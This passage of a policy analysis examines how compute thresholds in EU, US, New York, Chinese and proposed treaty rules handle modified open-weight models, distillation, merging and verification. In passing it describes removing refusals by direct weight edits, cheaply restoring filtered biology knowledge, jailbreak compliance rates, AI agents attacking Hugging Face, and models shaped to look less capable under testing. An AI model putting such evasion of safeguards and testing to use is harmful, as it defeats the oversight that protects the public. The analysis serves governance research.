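Chains of this size are still hypothetical. Even A would have to spend about $6 million and then give the result away for B to use. Smaller modifications are far more common and raise a more urgent problem.

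### Changes that need little computation

The modifications that matter most for safety can be among those that need the least compute. In an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, restoring filtered biology knowledge took 0.06% of the compute used to train the original model. A modifier could do that about 600 times before reaching one third of the original compute. Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals by editing the weights directly, without any training, so no limit on training compute could catch that change.

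Reinforcement learning can also add a lot of ability without approaching these limits. A third of the chip-hours that OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b would cost about $2.8 million. With a seven-figure budget, the attacker in OpenAI's study could therefore have spent $1 million or $2 million on retraining without becoming a provider under the one-third test. Chip-hours are only a rough measure of computation, because chips run less efficiently in some kinds of training than in others. The Commission also doesn't count the computation used to train reward models, the separate models that grade answers during reinforcement learning.

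Z.ai recently more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench through post-training alone. Because Z.ai did the work itself, the EU would add the compute it used to the model's cumulative total. If an outside company had achieved the same gain using no more than a third of the model's original training compute, it would not have become a provider under the Commission's numerical test.

These examples show that the size of an addition is a poor guide to which modifications deserve attention. They don't show that small additions usually make a model much more dangerous. Most fine-tuning serves ordinary purposes, and further training on hacking barely improved gpt-oss.

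### Distillation

A developer can also transfer ability without touching the stronger model's weights. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". Suppose a teacher with 100 billion active parameters writes 1 trillion tokens of text, and a company trains an 8-billion-parameter student on it. Writing takes only a forward pass, at about two operations per parameter for each token:

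training the student ≈ 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.8 × 10²² FLOP

writing the text ≈ 2 × (100 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 2 × 10²³ FLOP

If the text is private, the Commission counts both the computation used to generate it and the student's training toward the 10²⁵ limit, for a total of about 2.5 × 10²³. If the company also discards nine tenths of what the teacher generates, the computation used for the discarded text still counts. If the text is publicly accessible, the Commission counts only the student's training, since artificial text on the internet may be impossible to distinguish from other text. Only computation that directly adjusts the model's own weights counts toward the Commission's rough minimum of 10²³ for a general-purpose model, so this student is below that minimum whether the text is private or public.

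The teacher's own training doesn't count in any of these cases, even if it took 10²⁶ FLOP. A reasonable argument for excluding it is that a teacher may have thousands of students, and counting its full total would put all of them over the limit. But the exclusion means that much of a student's ability can come from computation that is not included in its count.

New York's original RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, briefly treated a model as a frontier model if a developer made it by distilling another frontier model. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. The developer also had to spend at least $5 million on the distillation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*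 (2025). That amount would buy about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a forty-fifth of the ordinary compute limit.

The March 2026 amendment removed the clause, as Cooley reports, and the amended definitions do not mention distillation. The old clause would have been difficult to enforce when a developer denied having used a particular teacher, and it would have missed cheap distillation. Still, it was the only one of these rules that accounted for what a student model gains from its teacher. Now even a very capable student is outside New York's law unless its own training passes 10²⁶ operations.

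### Merging

Merging combines the weights of existing models, often by averaging them:

merged weight = ½ × (weight in model 1 + weight in model 2)

Merging two models with 8 billion parameters each takes about 16 billion operations, which an ordinary laptop can perform in seconds. The Commission's total for a merged model includes the computation used to train all the weights that go into it. If each parent model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the merged model counts as 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and is over the limit, though it may be no more capable than either parent.

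The count is less clear when the parent models were built on the same base model. Suppose the base model took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and each parent received another 10²⁴ FLOP of training. The merged model's total is 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the shared training counts once and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it counts twice. Counting it once makes more sense because it happened only once, but the Commission's guidelines do not address this.

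Whichever total is right, the person who merged the models used almost no computation, so they would not normally become a provider under the one-third rule. The American laws count "other material modifications" toward a model's total, a phrase that could cover merging, but averaging the weights adds almost nothing to that total.

### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept all of this and still defend them as a first filter. On this view, the threshold only has to pick out models that need closer testing, and the tests then establish what those models can do. The threshold can also apply before a model is trained. EU providers must estimate total training compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that they will pass 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

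The EU can correct its filter's errors in both directions. A provider whose model is over the limit can try to show that the model does not match the most advanced ones, but the provider bears the burden of proof and cannot use safeguards as an argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It could designate the 1.1 × 10²⁵ model in the example, or a small student model with unusual abilities. But the Commission would first have to learn that the model was dangerous, and whoever modified the model has no duty to report it.

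The figures also need updating as training runs use more compute. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably pass the EU's limit in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and may recommend changes, according to the National Law Review.

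Raising the limit would spare many ordinary models unnecessary paperwork, but it would also exempt more work on open weights from risk assessment. If the EU raised its limit to 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer of a 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP base model would no longer have to assess systemic risk, and modifiers could add almost 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP without having to assess it.

One repair would be to set a lower notification limit for models whose weights the developer plans to publish. If modifiers can add up to a third without becoming responsible, the limit that allows for one of them is:

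limit for open-weight base models = 10²⁵ ÷ (1 + ⅓) = 7.5 × 10²⁴

The 9 × 10²⁴ base model would be over this limit, so its developer would have to assess it before release. Allowing for four modifiers in a row would lower the limit to about 3.2 × 10²⁴ and cover many more models, most of them probably harmless. Neither limit would help with the removal of refusals or other changes that take little compute unless the assessment included them. The early draft of SB 1047 took the right approach to this by using compute to decide which developers had to test their models and counting dangerous abilities even if they would appear only after someone else's fine-tuning.

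## Which open-weight models do governments' rules cover?

A counting rule has no effect on a model that the law exempts. In August 2026 the US government left open-weight models out of its new testing programme. The European Union places lighter duties on some open-weight models, but not on the most advanced ones. China has proposed export controls that would apply when a company publicly releases a model's weights, but not when foreigners use the same model through a website.

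### The American testing programme

In 2024, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them. In its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence of the risks, and act if the evidence warranted it.

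In June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a test for one of those risks, hacking. Officials develop classified benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for that decision while still working on a model, then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order does not authorise requiring a licence to develop or publish a model.

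The order doesn't mention open weights. Its timing would suit open-weight models well, because the government would see the model while the developer could still decide not to publish it. But the test covers only hacking, and the argument for caution about open release is strongest in biology.

On 4 August officials told leading AI companies that open-weight models would be exempt from the programme. News reports described the exemption differently. Ramkumar (2026) wrote in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that it applied to open models made by US companies. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, focused on Chinese models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the policy did not apply to any open-weight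 models.

These accounts are compatible. According to Ramkumar's sources, the programme covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, which leaves out open-weight models from any country. Exempting Chinese open-weight models made little practical difference, since a Chinese company was never likely to voluntarily lend the NSA an unreleased model. Exempting American ones mattered more, because Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI all publish weights.

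### Whether the exemption can lapse

The exemption may be temporary. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that open-weight models might face review later if their abilities made a breakthrough. A week after the meeting, WIRED reported that the White House was preparing to include open models in its reviews once they reached the frontier, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). iXBT's *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026) reports that a White House official named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as examples of frontier-level models, and that WIRED expected the change within months.

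Whether the government tests open-weight models depends largely on whether the frontier is a fixed level or a moving one. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in hacking. If the level stays where Mythos was in April, the first open-weight model would have reached it around October or November. If the level rises with the best closed models, open-weight models could stay a few months behind it indefinitely, in which case the government would never test them, however good at hacking they became.

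The public can't tell which version the government chose. In September the framework was still confidential, and neither the government nor the companies had to release results or say who had taken part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The tests were still voluntary when officials discussed them at a later White House meeting, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*.

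A separate agreement does include companies that publish weights, among them Meta and Nvidia. On 29 September the president and the leaders of six technology companies signed voluntary commitments on controls and audits for advanced models, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year. An auditor could check how Meta tested a model before publishing it, but monitoring after release would cover only the copies that Meta runs itself.

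*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a June discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, includes a report on the security of model weights, data centres and open source. Cybersecurity Dive describes House legislation that would have the Government Accountability Office audit how well companies protect their weights and how secure the open-source ecosystem is. The bill would also create centres to test AI models' abilities and weaknesses. The audit could help prevent the theft of closed models, but it would not determine whether a developer may publish a dangerous model's weights.

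### The European exemption and its limit

Article 53 of the EU AI Act normally requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. The Act waives both duties for a provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and information on its use. Such a provider must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

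Many open-weight models don't qualify for the EU's open-source exemption, because the licence must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that restrict companies with very many users, as Meta's Llama licences do. A provider that charges for the model also loses the exemption.

The exemption also ends once a model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider then has all the duties for such models, including reporting serious incidents, even if it has published everything. The EU therefore gives no special treatment to the models for which the American exemption matters most. Gomes points out that smaller open-weight models may stay below the threshold, although people can run and modify them on ordinary computers.

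The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall would work for a closed service but not for weights people have already downloaded, so for an open-weight model the useful part of the law is the assessment before release. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Those models include Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

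### China's support for open models and its proposed controls

China's leaders have promoted open models. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", The Wire China reports. In the same speech, he warned about how fast AI is advancing.

Three months later China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. Companies could not export six of the AI technologies at all and would need a licence for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* explains that a large model's weights would need a licence if the model met any one of these conditions:

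- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety, training efficiency or number of uses.

The compute condition covered no released Chinese model in October. ChinaTalk puts the largest training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit, but lists four models with more than two trillion parameters. The two conditions give such different results because many Chinese models use only a small part of their parameters at each step. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion. By the usual formula, it would reach the compute limit only after training on this many tokens:

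10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴

That is 160 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as Qwen3-8B's developer used. Total parameter count is a better way to identify the best Chinese models, but a developer could avoid that condition by limiting its model to 1.9 trillion parameters.

The ranking condition is broader and less closely related to danger. Colville notes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. Such popularity might bring a cheap, fairly harmless model under the controls. A model could also leave the top ten, and perhaps the controls, just because other models overtook it.

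The controls would not cover weights that are already public. For new open releases, the government promises "automatic licensing", which would let an export go ahead once the company had registered it, according to a ministry spokesperson in Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Colville expects the government to use the process mainly for monitoring. But no procedure exists yet for automatically licensing technology. Automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days, and the ministries could later use a similar delay to hold up a release. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, also reads the proposal as Beijing making clear that it can stop the flow of models, though it isn't doing so.

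China's expanded export controls on AI were still a proposal in early December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), but a temporary duty to register exports has applied since 16 October. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. Neither the controls nor the registration duty applies when foreign customers use a controlled model through a website, an app or a developer interface. China's controls would therefore cover open-weight releases, which the United States exempted, but not this hosted access, which the United States wants to test.

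| Rule | Closed model | Open-weight model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing programme | Covered if American and among the best at hacking | Exempt in August; the White House planned to include the most capable | Voluntary and unpublished when last reported |
| EU AI Act | Covered | Fewer duties under a free licence, unless the model has systemic risk | In force |
| Chinese proposal | Use through an online service is outside the controls | Automatic licence for models over any of the limits | Draft, with temporary registration in force |

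The difference reflects what each government is trying to prevent. ChinaTalk sees the rules for advanced models as mainly protecting Chinese intellectual property, which a company gives away when it releases weights but not when it offers access to a chatbot. The ministry says the rules are meant to prevent misuse, including attacks on critical infrastructure by "non-state actors", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

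### China's ban on exporting hacking tools

One of the outright bans is clearly aimed at misuse. It covers AI technology that generates malicious code and evades detection, if the technology meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems (Akin, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions*, 2026). The promise of automatic licences doesn't extend to prohibited technologies, only to restricted ones, so this ban is the closest any of the three governments has come to forbidding an open release because of the model's capabilities.

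Developers have already changed their releases. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba announced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons, since a company can charge more for a model that nobody else can host.

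How much these changes help depends on whether Chinese officials test a model as released or after modification. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving offensive material out of the training data makes misuse harder but can't eliminate the risk. If officials test only the published version, the ban could favor models that only look less capable.

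### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

The American exemption followed a public argument about what, if anything, the government should do about open models. Kimi K3's release had prompted some officials to consider action against them, and companies responded with the letter of 24 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The letter had 77 signatories at first, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, and later more than 200. Google and OpenAI signed within days, leaving Anthropic as the only leading American developer that had not, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

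The signatories of the letter, which Microsoft published, argue for open models on grounds of safety as well as competition. They say closed models can also be broken into or misused, and can fail in ways that outsiders can't see. If the world relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. Open models let many researchers look for faults and develop safeguards. The signatories therefore want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and warn that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas.

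Amodei agrees that a ban would be a mistake. In his post for Anthropic, he argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese open models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and such a government could keep its most dangerous model secret. He would address that by restricting chip sales and stopping companies from training on the outputs of American models on an industrial scale.

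To address misuse, he relies on mandatory testing of capable models, both open and closed. The tests would cover hacking ability, biological risk and alignment. They would not apply to the weaker models that start-ups and universities produce. He also mentions that "modular training", a method Anthropic has studied with AE Studio, might make open weights safer.

The two sides largely agree on bans but differ over whether a government should act before anyone has demonstrated harm. Waiting for evidence is reasonable for a closed service, which the developer can change once the evidence arrives. It is much riskier for published weights, because an attacker may be the one to demonstrate the harm, and nobody can recall the model afterwards. Signatories could accept a test before release and still oppose a ban, since the letter calls for rigorous evaluation. But they would have good reason to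 ask who runs the test, because Anthropic competes with open models, and a slow or badly designed test would hurt a small publisher of weights more than it would hurt Anthropic.

American AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting it to companies that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. The institute hopes this will win back developers from Chinese models, which made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models.

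Under this plan, a company would have to publish models that are good enough to compete with Chinese ones but safe enough to release. The institute concedes that this range is narrow. It exists only if models can become more useful without becoming equally dangerous, for example by writing excellent software but knowing little virology. This may not be possible for hacking, because a model good enough to win over software developers will probably also be good at finding security flaws. A fixed schedule would also put pressure on the evaluators whenever a model was due for release but had not passed.

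One of the institute's arguments for American models is that they refuse more malicious requests. In government tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests that used common jailbreaking tricks, compared with 8% for American reference models. This difference matters to ordinary users and to companies that build products on these models. The argument is weaker for worst-case capability, because someone can modify an American open-weight model to remove its refusals too.

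### Whether defenders need open models

The attack on Hugging Face is a strong example for supporters of open weights. The company used an open-weight model to investigate the attack after closed models had blocked the work. According to the Manhattan Institute, the model was GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face could run on its own servers. The attackers were OpenAI's agents, so the episode also supports the letter's claim that closed models are not inherently safe.

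It is weaker evidence against testing, because a requirement to test GLM-5.2 before release would have deprived Hugging Face of the model only if the model had failed or the test had delayed its release by more than a few weeks.

Attackers have also used open models. Ding and Anderson cite a finding by researchers at the security company CrowdStrike that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Neither example shows whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. To find out, researchers would need to compare how quickly each side benefits from the same release.

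### Whether exemptions reward publishing a risky model

An exemption for open weights gives a developer a way to avoid review, namely to publish. Whether the developer would use it depends on a comparison:

publish to avoid review if: cost of the review > income lost by publishing

Suppose a company expects a new closed model to earn $100 million a month. A 30-day review would delay at most about $100 million of income. If publishing the weights let other companies host the model and reduced its income by 30% for a year, the company would lose $360 million, so it would not publish just to get the exemption. A company that earns its money from chips might lose nothing by publishing, but it would probably have published even without the exemption.

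The incentive is therefore likely to affect only developers that were already undecided about publishing their weights. More often, the exemption lets companies that always meant to publish do so without a government test. There is no sign that the exemption influenced Meta's decision to open Muse Spark 1.2, and Ramkumar's sources thought Meta might not have to submit its closed models anyway.

The incentive would be stronger if testing were mandatory or took longer than 30 days. Although the programme is voluntary, industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping it would be risky, and OpenAI delayed a group of products while officials finished the framework. The EU has largely avoided the problem, because publishing a model exempts its provider from only some paperwork, and the exemption ends once the model has systemic risk.

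China's proposal instead gives companies a reason to rush out large models before the rule becomes final, ChinaTalk points out, because the controls would not apply to technology that is already public. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software for running AI models more efficiently, which Colville thinks the controls might cover. The timing suggests that DeepSeek was responding to the proposal, but it may have planned the release long before. A final rule could reduce the incentive to rush by exempting only what was public on the day of the announcement.

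### Whether national rules push releases abroad

The letter's warning about driving innovation overseas is plausible, but the popularity of Chinese models doesn't prove it. Chinese open models overtook American ones while the United States placed no restrictions on publishing weights. The Manhattan Institute attributes their success largely to price, and to the fact that American companies publish rarely and unpredictably, partly because they fear rivals will copy their models. These are business decisions that an exemption from testing does little to change.

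A developer cannot always escape a rule by moving. ChinaTalk gives the example of Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities reviewed the deal, and the parties had to reverse it. The new proposal would require a licence for similar sales. The EU's rules apply to any provider that offers a model in the EU, wherever the provider is based. A company can respond by withholding rights to its models from people and companies based in the EU, as Meta did with Llama 4, but that does not stop anyone in Europe from obtaining a copy.

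Gomes is more concerned about users than about developers. Only 39 countries host public cloud computing regions, and 30 of those offer the chips that advanced AI needs. For most of the others, a downloaded model is one of the few ways to run AI under their own control. If rich countries restrict open models without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to unofficial copies, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation, making their activity harder for regulators to see.

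As evidence, Gomes cites the smuggling of AI chips and a survey in which 69% of cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Both show that people get around restrictions on things they want, but neither measures what happens when a government restricts open weights. The argument is much stronger against a ban than against a test that most models would pass, because a test would delay every model but keep only the failing ones from users.

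Even so, a test in one country can't stop a developer in another from publishing a similar model that anyone could download. Amodei accepts this and writes that testing would have to be global to be effective, with the Chinese government taking part. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible because AI-designed biological weapons would threaten China too.

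## Can an international cap on AI hold when capable weights are already public?

Some researchers propose going further than global testing, with a treaty that would cap AI training everywhere. Dozens of capable models would already be on computers around the world when such a treaty took effect.

### New training and existing models

A training cap limits a flow, namely the new models that developers produce. A limit on holdings would apply to a stock, meaning all the models that already exist. For any one state, that stock has two parts:

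models available to a state = its own closed models + all public models

Suppose one state has 5 closed models, its rival has 3, and another 40 are public. A treaty could make both states give up closed models, but they and every other state would still have the 40 public ones. Neither side would gain anything by demanding that the other delete its copies, because the other could download them again the next day.

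*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why new training is easier to restrict than existing models. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The weights of the top open models come to about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even closed models are hard to remove, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and a state can't prove to its rivals that it has deleted them all. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and considers the public release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse.

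### How the MIRI draft treats existing models

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. Four of its researchers, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They concede that neither country is ready to sign it. The draft has four main numerical limits:

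| What the limit covers | Level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | Above 10²² FLOP | Advance report, monitoring, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Post-training | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training run | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| A cluster of AI chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Registration, and a place in a monitored facility |

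An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10²⁴. None of these models would break the treaty, because the limit applies only to new runs. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using the public ones, so they aim to prevent large modifications instead. They count any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, which has a lower limit, so a company couldn't add almost 10²⁴ FLOP to gpt-oss-120b by calling the work a new training run.

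At first, the post-training limit would probably matter more than the training limit. A new model could lawfully use only a fifth of the computation used to train gpt-oss-120b, so most people who wanted a capable model would start from public weights. The post-training limit is strict compared with existing law. It lets a modifier add 2% to the computation behind gpt-oss-120b, whereas the EU's guidelines let a modifier add a third before taking on a provider's duties.

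But the limit applies to each run, and the articles on training have no rule on whether successive runs count toward one total. If ten companies in turn each added 9 × 10²² FLOP to the latest version of a model, together they would add nine times the limit. Each run would need inspectors' approval, so inspectors could refuse the later ones, but the text wouldn't require them to.

### What sixteen chips can do

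A cluster of exactly 16 H100s needs no registration. Its peak speed is 15,840 TFLOP/s, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. If it runs at 40% of that, the time it needs to reach the post-training limit is:

10²³ ÷ (0.4 × 1.584 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, or six months

Scher and colleagues make more generous assumptions, with faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization. By their figures, the cluster reaches 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. They chose 16 chips partly because a two-year run would be an impractical way to break the training limit on unregistered hardware. But the limit for existing models is ten times lower, at 10²³ FLOP, and at their speed the same cluster would reach it in 73 days.

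Most of the adaptations that worry regulators need far less than that. Fine-tuning a model with 5 billion active parameters, about as many as gpt-oss-120b has, on 100 million tokens takes:

6 × (5 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or eight minutes on the same cluster at 40%

| Change to an existing model | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s at 40% | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals by editing the weights directly | Almost none | Almost none | Probably not a training run |
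| Fine-tuning 5 billion active parameters on 100 million tokens | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 8 minutes | No report |
| Restoring filtered biology knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues did | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 33 minutes | No report |
| Retraining with $1 million of computation at $4 per chip-hour | 3.6 × 10²³ | 1.8 years | Prohibited |

The eight-minute run would have to be more than 3,000 times larger to require reporting. A compute cap can therefore prevent the long, compute-intensive retraining that might make a model much more capable overall, but removing a model's refusals or restoring knowledge that its developer left out takes too little compute to be detected. The last row corresponds to the low end of the budget that OpenAI assumed for an attacker on gpt-oss, and most of that attacker's gain in biology came from steps that use too little compute to reach the cap.

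The limit on chips sometimes helps where the limit on computation doesn't. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the weights of Kimi K3, which would take up 1,400 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per parameter. Retraining the whole model would normally require a larger cluster, which the owner would have to register. But inspectors there would have no clear ground to stop a short run, because the draft allows any training below 10²² FLOP without approval. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that clusters under the 16-chip registration limit could together exceed the training limit, and recommends a registration limit on memory as well.

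### What inspectors could verify

Inspectors would first have to find the chips outside registered facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws 10 megawatts and needs unusual cooling equipment. A data centre with 1,000 has cooling like that of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Sales records and informants can reveal more. Even so, about a million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips may have no traceable owner. If all of those were H100s, they would make 62,500 clusters of 16.

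The draft gives countries 120 days to register every covered cluster, but the timetable in its appendix is slower for small ones. Authorities would find clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day, those of 100 by about day 100, and those near the 16-chip threshold in the second year. A cluster of 100 H100s running at 40% utilization could reach the post-training limit in 29 days. The ban on large modifications would therefore be weakest in its first months, when people would have the most reason to hurry.

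Operators of registered facilities could use "compute accounting". *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes this as producing verifiable records of every workload and showing that together they account for the facility's whole capacity, which leaves no room for a prohibited run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a small share of computation could fall within the method's margin of error. At 40% of peak, 10,000 H100s perform about 3.4 × 10²³ operations a day. If the records left 1% of that unexplained, the gap would be too small for a reportable run but large enough for more than 1,000 of the eight-minute runs.

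Other methods depend on cooperation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents a system that records a model's internal states during fine-tuning, so that a customer can later recompute selected steps and check that the company did the work it promised. This could help confirm a declared run, but it gives no information about undeclared runs. For monitoring how people use a model, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe one promising approach, keeping the weights inside a data centre and monitoring it closely. Weights that are already public can no longer be contained this way.

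### Other treaty proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and studies of verification. Four of them specify a compute limit: the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Rule for modifying an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | Monitored above 10²², prohibited above 10²³ |
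| *Toward a Global Regime* | 10²⁵ FLOP | No separate limit |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | Licence for changes that increase capabilities |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | No separate limit |

*A Narrow Path* comes closest to addressing the danger directly, because it could require a licence for a small training run that makes a model more dangerous. But a regulator would be no better able to detect that run than under the MIRI draft. For public models, the licence would mostly restrain companies that already intend to obey the law.

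A separate limit on modification is still worth having. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in pre-training. For gpt-oss-120b, 1% would be about 5 × 10²² FLOP. That would be enough to require approval under the MIRI draft, but the next lowest limit in the table is 200 times as high.

### Why a cap could still work

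Supporters of a cap can reply that it doesn't need to stop small adaptations. The MIRI draft treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, and eight minutes of fine-tuning won't turn gpt-oss-120b into a superintelligence. If larger advances need much larger training runs, a cap on those runs would prevent such advances, and other laws can deal with ordinary misuse.

A cap would also limit what becomes public later. Open-weight models have been matching the best closed models after roughly three to seven months, partly because their developers train them on the closed models' outputs. If nobody could train a more advanced closed model, open developers would have no better outputs to train on, and the cap would apply to them too. Defenders would then face a fairly stable set of public models instead of a better one every few months.

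This argument is good as long as the models that are already public aren't too dangerous to leave in use. Scher and colleagues assumed they weren't, writing that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They acknowledge that a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run would require controls on use as well as on training. Barnett uses a stricter standard, counting a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to become so. A single public model that was dangerous by this worst-case standard would undermine a treaty that limits only training.

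The assumption needs to be tested again before anyone signs a treaty. Public models have improved a lot since August 2025, and GLM-5.3 has produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox. That is far from a catastrophe, but the set of models that a treaty would leave alone grows more capable every month that governments wait.

### Better methods

A fixed limit also weakens as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If g is that factor, then after t years a run at the post-training limit does as much as a larger run would have done at the start:

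equivalent computation = 10²³ × gᵗ

With g at 3, a lawful run would be equivalent to 10²⁴ FLOP after about 25 months. With g at 60, it would take less than seven months. These estimates are for training in general, so they may not hold for retraining a finished model. Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden jumps than steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A similar advance in fine-tuning could threaten the agreement with little warning.

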